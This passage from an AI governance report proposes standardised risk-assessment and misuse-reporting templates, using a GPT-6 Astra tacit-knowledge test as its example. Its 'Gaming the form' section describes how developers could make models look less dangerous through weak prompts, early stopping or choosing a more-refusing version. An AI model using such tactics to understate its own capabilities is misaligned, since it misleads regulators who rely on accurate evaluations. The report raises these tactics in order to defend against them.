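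### A template for risk assessments

The second template is also a synthesis, mainly of STREAM and the proposals by Bowen and colleagues. Its example is OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra's tacit knowledge about laboratory work. "New" marks a requirement that goes beyond both sources.

| Field | Origin | GPT-6 Astra, tacit-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | STREAM | GPT-6 Astra, in a form that still refused some questions |
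| Measured refusal rate | New | 16 of 60 questions refused or only partly answered (27%) |
| Elicitation effort | STREAM | OpenAI's general rule is to use the strongest settings and best supporting software |
| Threshold | STREAM | 80%, based on the experts' most common answers |
| Result without safeguards | Bowen and colleagues | **Empty**; the published helpful-only scores are for other tests |
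| Result with safeguards | Bowen and colleagues | 99.8% safe responses, on a different set of biology prompts |
| Uncertainty | STREAM | About 51% to 74% for the raw score of 63%, calculated from the number of questions |
| Outside checks | STREAM; Bowen and colleagues | SecureBio ran its own tests and scored refusals differently |
| Result that would change the conclusion | STREAM | No fixed rule; OpenAI's advisers consider all the evidence together |

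Filling in the empty field would show whether Astra passed, which now depends on how testers count refusals. A helpful-only version could have answered the 16 remaining questions, and OpenAI already had one for its other tests.

In the elicitation field, companies should report how many attempts the model had, what tools it could use and how much computing time it got. Some common guidance already exists. NAAIMES (2026), in a guide on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, takes testers through planning an evaluation, running elicitation experiments, tracking the results and fixing errors. A company could state which of these steps it followed and where it did something different.

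The results with safeguards came from different prompts, so they can't show how much the safeguards reduced Astra's score on this test. A company could run the same questions on the model with and without safeguards, then add more realistic dangerous requests to test refusals. Two companies' scores won't be comparable if the companies use different tests, even if they report them on identical forms. Each company should run at least one shared test in each subject, in the version the test's creators recommend, alongside any tests of its own.

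### Cost to small developers

Common rules could burden companies with few staff. In the first Hiroshima round, only six of the 24 organisations had fewer than 250 employees. Bogen and colleagues found that small companies often lacked the people and policy knowledge to complete the report, and sometimes couldn't get information from the larger companies whose models they used. The OECD (2026) expects its simpler second version to help small companies.

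Most of the work in an assessment is testing the model, since filling in nine fields takes little time. The rules could therefore depend on what a company does. A small business that builds an app on Claude would report misuse of its own service, while Anthropic would test the model. A developer with several similar models could report only on the most dangerous one, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes for models that companies use internally.

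A size exemption is harder to justify for a company that publishes the weights of a very capable model. Even if the company has little revenue, it can't take the model back once people have downloaded it. Government institutes could run the shared tests for such companies.

### Gaming the form

Companies may also learn to fill out the form well without becoming safer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting AI test results in a common format, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test. It says its own completeness scores measure only the documentation.

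A company can distort its results even when regulators have a standard test. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars. Regulators had comparable numbers, but the numbers didn't reflect how much the cars polluted on the road. An AI developer could make a model look less dangerous with much less effort, by using weak prompts, stopping a test early or choosing a version of the model that refuses more often.

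The template makes some of these tricks easier to notice, because the company would have to report its refusal rate and elicitation effort. The company could still lie, so someone needs to repeat a few of the tests without telling it in advance which ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also proposes that companies present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions. A company would probably choose arguments it could answer, but outside experts could then point out what it had missed.

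Companies can also manipulate misuse figures. The template counts an account as "reviewed" only if staff examined it. Otherwise, a company could count every account its software had scanned and claim to have reviewed hundreds of millions. A company could also inflate its total number of bans by including spam accounts, so it should break that total down by type of misuse.

### False precision

Numbers can make weak evidence look strong. Astra scored 90% on the tacit-knowledge test when refusals were counted as correct, which is the more alarming way to score it. Even then, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so its lower end is almost exactly at the threshold. The true refusal rate, measured at 27%, could reasonably be anywhere from 17% to 39%. Ranking Astra above a model that scored 87% would mean very little.

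These intervals account only for chance in which questions were in the test, not for the possibility that the test measures the wrong skill or that better prompts would raise the score. Similarly, a hacker with a severity score of 57 isn't clearly more dangerous than one with 54, because both scores depend on how Anthropic chose to combine different kinds of evidence.

Leaving the numbers out would be worse, because readers would have to rely on the company's choice of words. Companies should publish scores with ranges, group misuse cases into a few broad categories, and avoid combining everything into one safety grade.

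### Penalising those who look hardest

Because the number of bans depends partly on detection, a company that looks hard for misuse can appear more dangerous than a competitor that hardly looks. One remedy would be to measure detection directly, which none of the proposals above includes. Outside testers could open 100 accounts and imitate known kinds of misuse, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. If the company caught 60 of them and had banned 600 real offenders, readers could estimate the total number of offenders as:

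*accounts banned ÷ share of test accounts caught = 600 ÷ 0.60 = 1,000*

With only 100 test accounts, the detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 50% to 69%, which gives a total of roughly 870 to 1,200. Real offenders may also hide better than the testers, in which case the true total is higher. But the company would have a reason to look harder for offenders, because a high detection rate would count in its favour.

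Risk assessment results also depend on how thoroughly the developer tests. A developer that spends months trying to bring out dangerous abilities will probably find more of them than a developer that runs a few quick tests. If developers report their testing effort next to the score, readers can distinguish a safe model from a poorly tested one. When a low score comes from a weak test, regulators should treat the model's risk as unknown.

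### Who could set and check the rules

The OECD and ETSI are well placed to define the misuse fields because they have already written most of the vocabulary. STREAM's creators could extend their checklist to hacking, which McCaslin and colleagues think would be relatively straightforward. NIST, the American standards agency, could bring companies and researchers together. It held a workshop on incident reporting in May 2026, for which the Frontier Model Forum prepared slides.

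The Frontier Model Forum wants to make the various reporting systems compatible, according to its February 2026 progress update. Its technical knowledge would be valuable, but its members shouldn't have the final word on figures that the public will use to judge them. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist rules that make them comparable if the results would expose their weaknesses.

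A standards body can't force anyone to use its form, but the European Commission could ask for the form's fields when it next revises its Code of Practice, and New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements. One form could serve several authorities. The IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* already offers a single format for reporting on internal AI use, designed for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

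Not every case should trigger a formal report. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers how compulsory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. An AI company could report serious misuse incidents individually and include near misses in its regular totals. The public would then learn how often safeguards nearly failed, and engineers could discuss the details in private.

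Checking the answers requires access to records and models. AI safety institutes could repeat a sample of the tests, including some on helpful-only models, and publish whether they got similar results. Auditors could check whether the company correctly classified a random sample of banned accounts. Both should be able to publish disagreements without the company's permission.

Governments and large customers could encourage companies to take part before any law requires it. Bogen and colleagues suggest that they give companies credit for good reports when awarding contracts or funding. A large developer could also add the assessment fields to its own safety framework, which California could then enforce.
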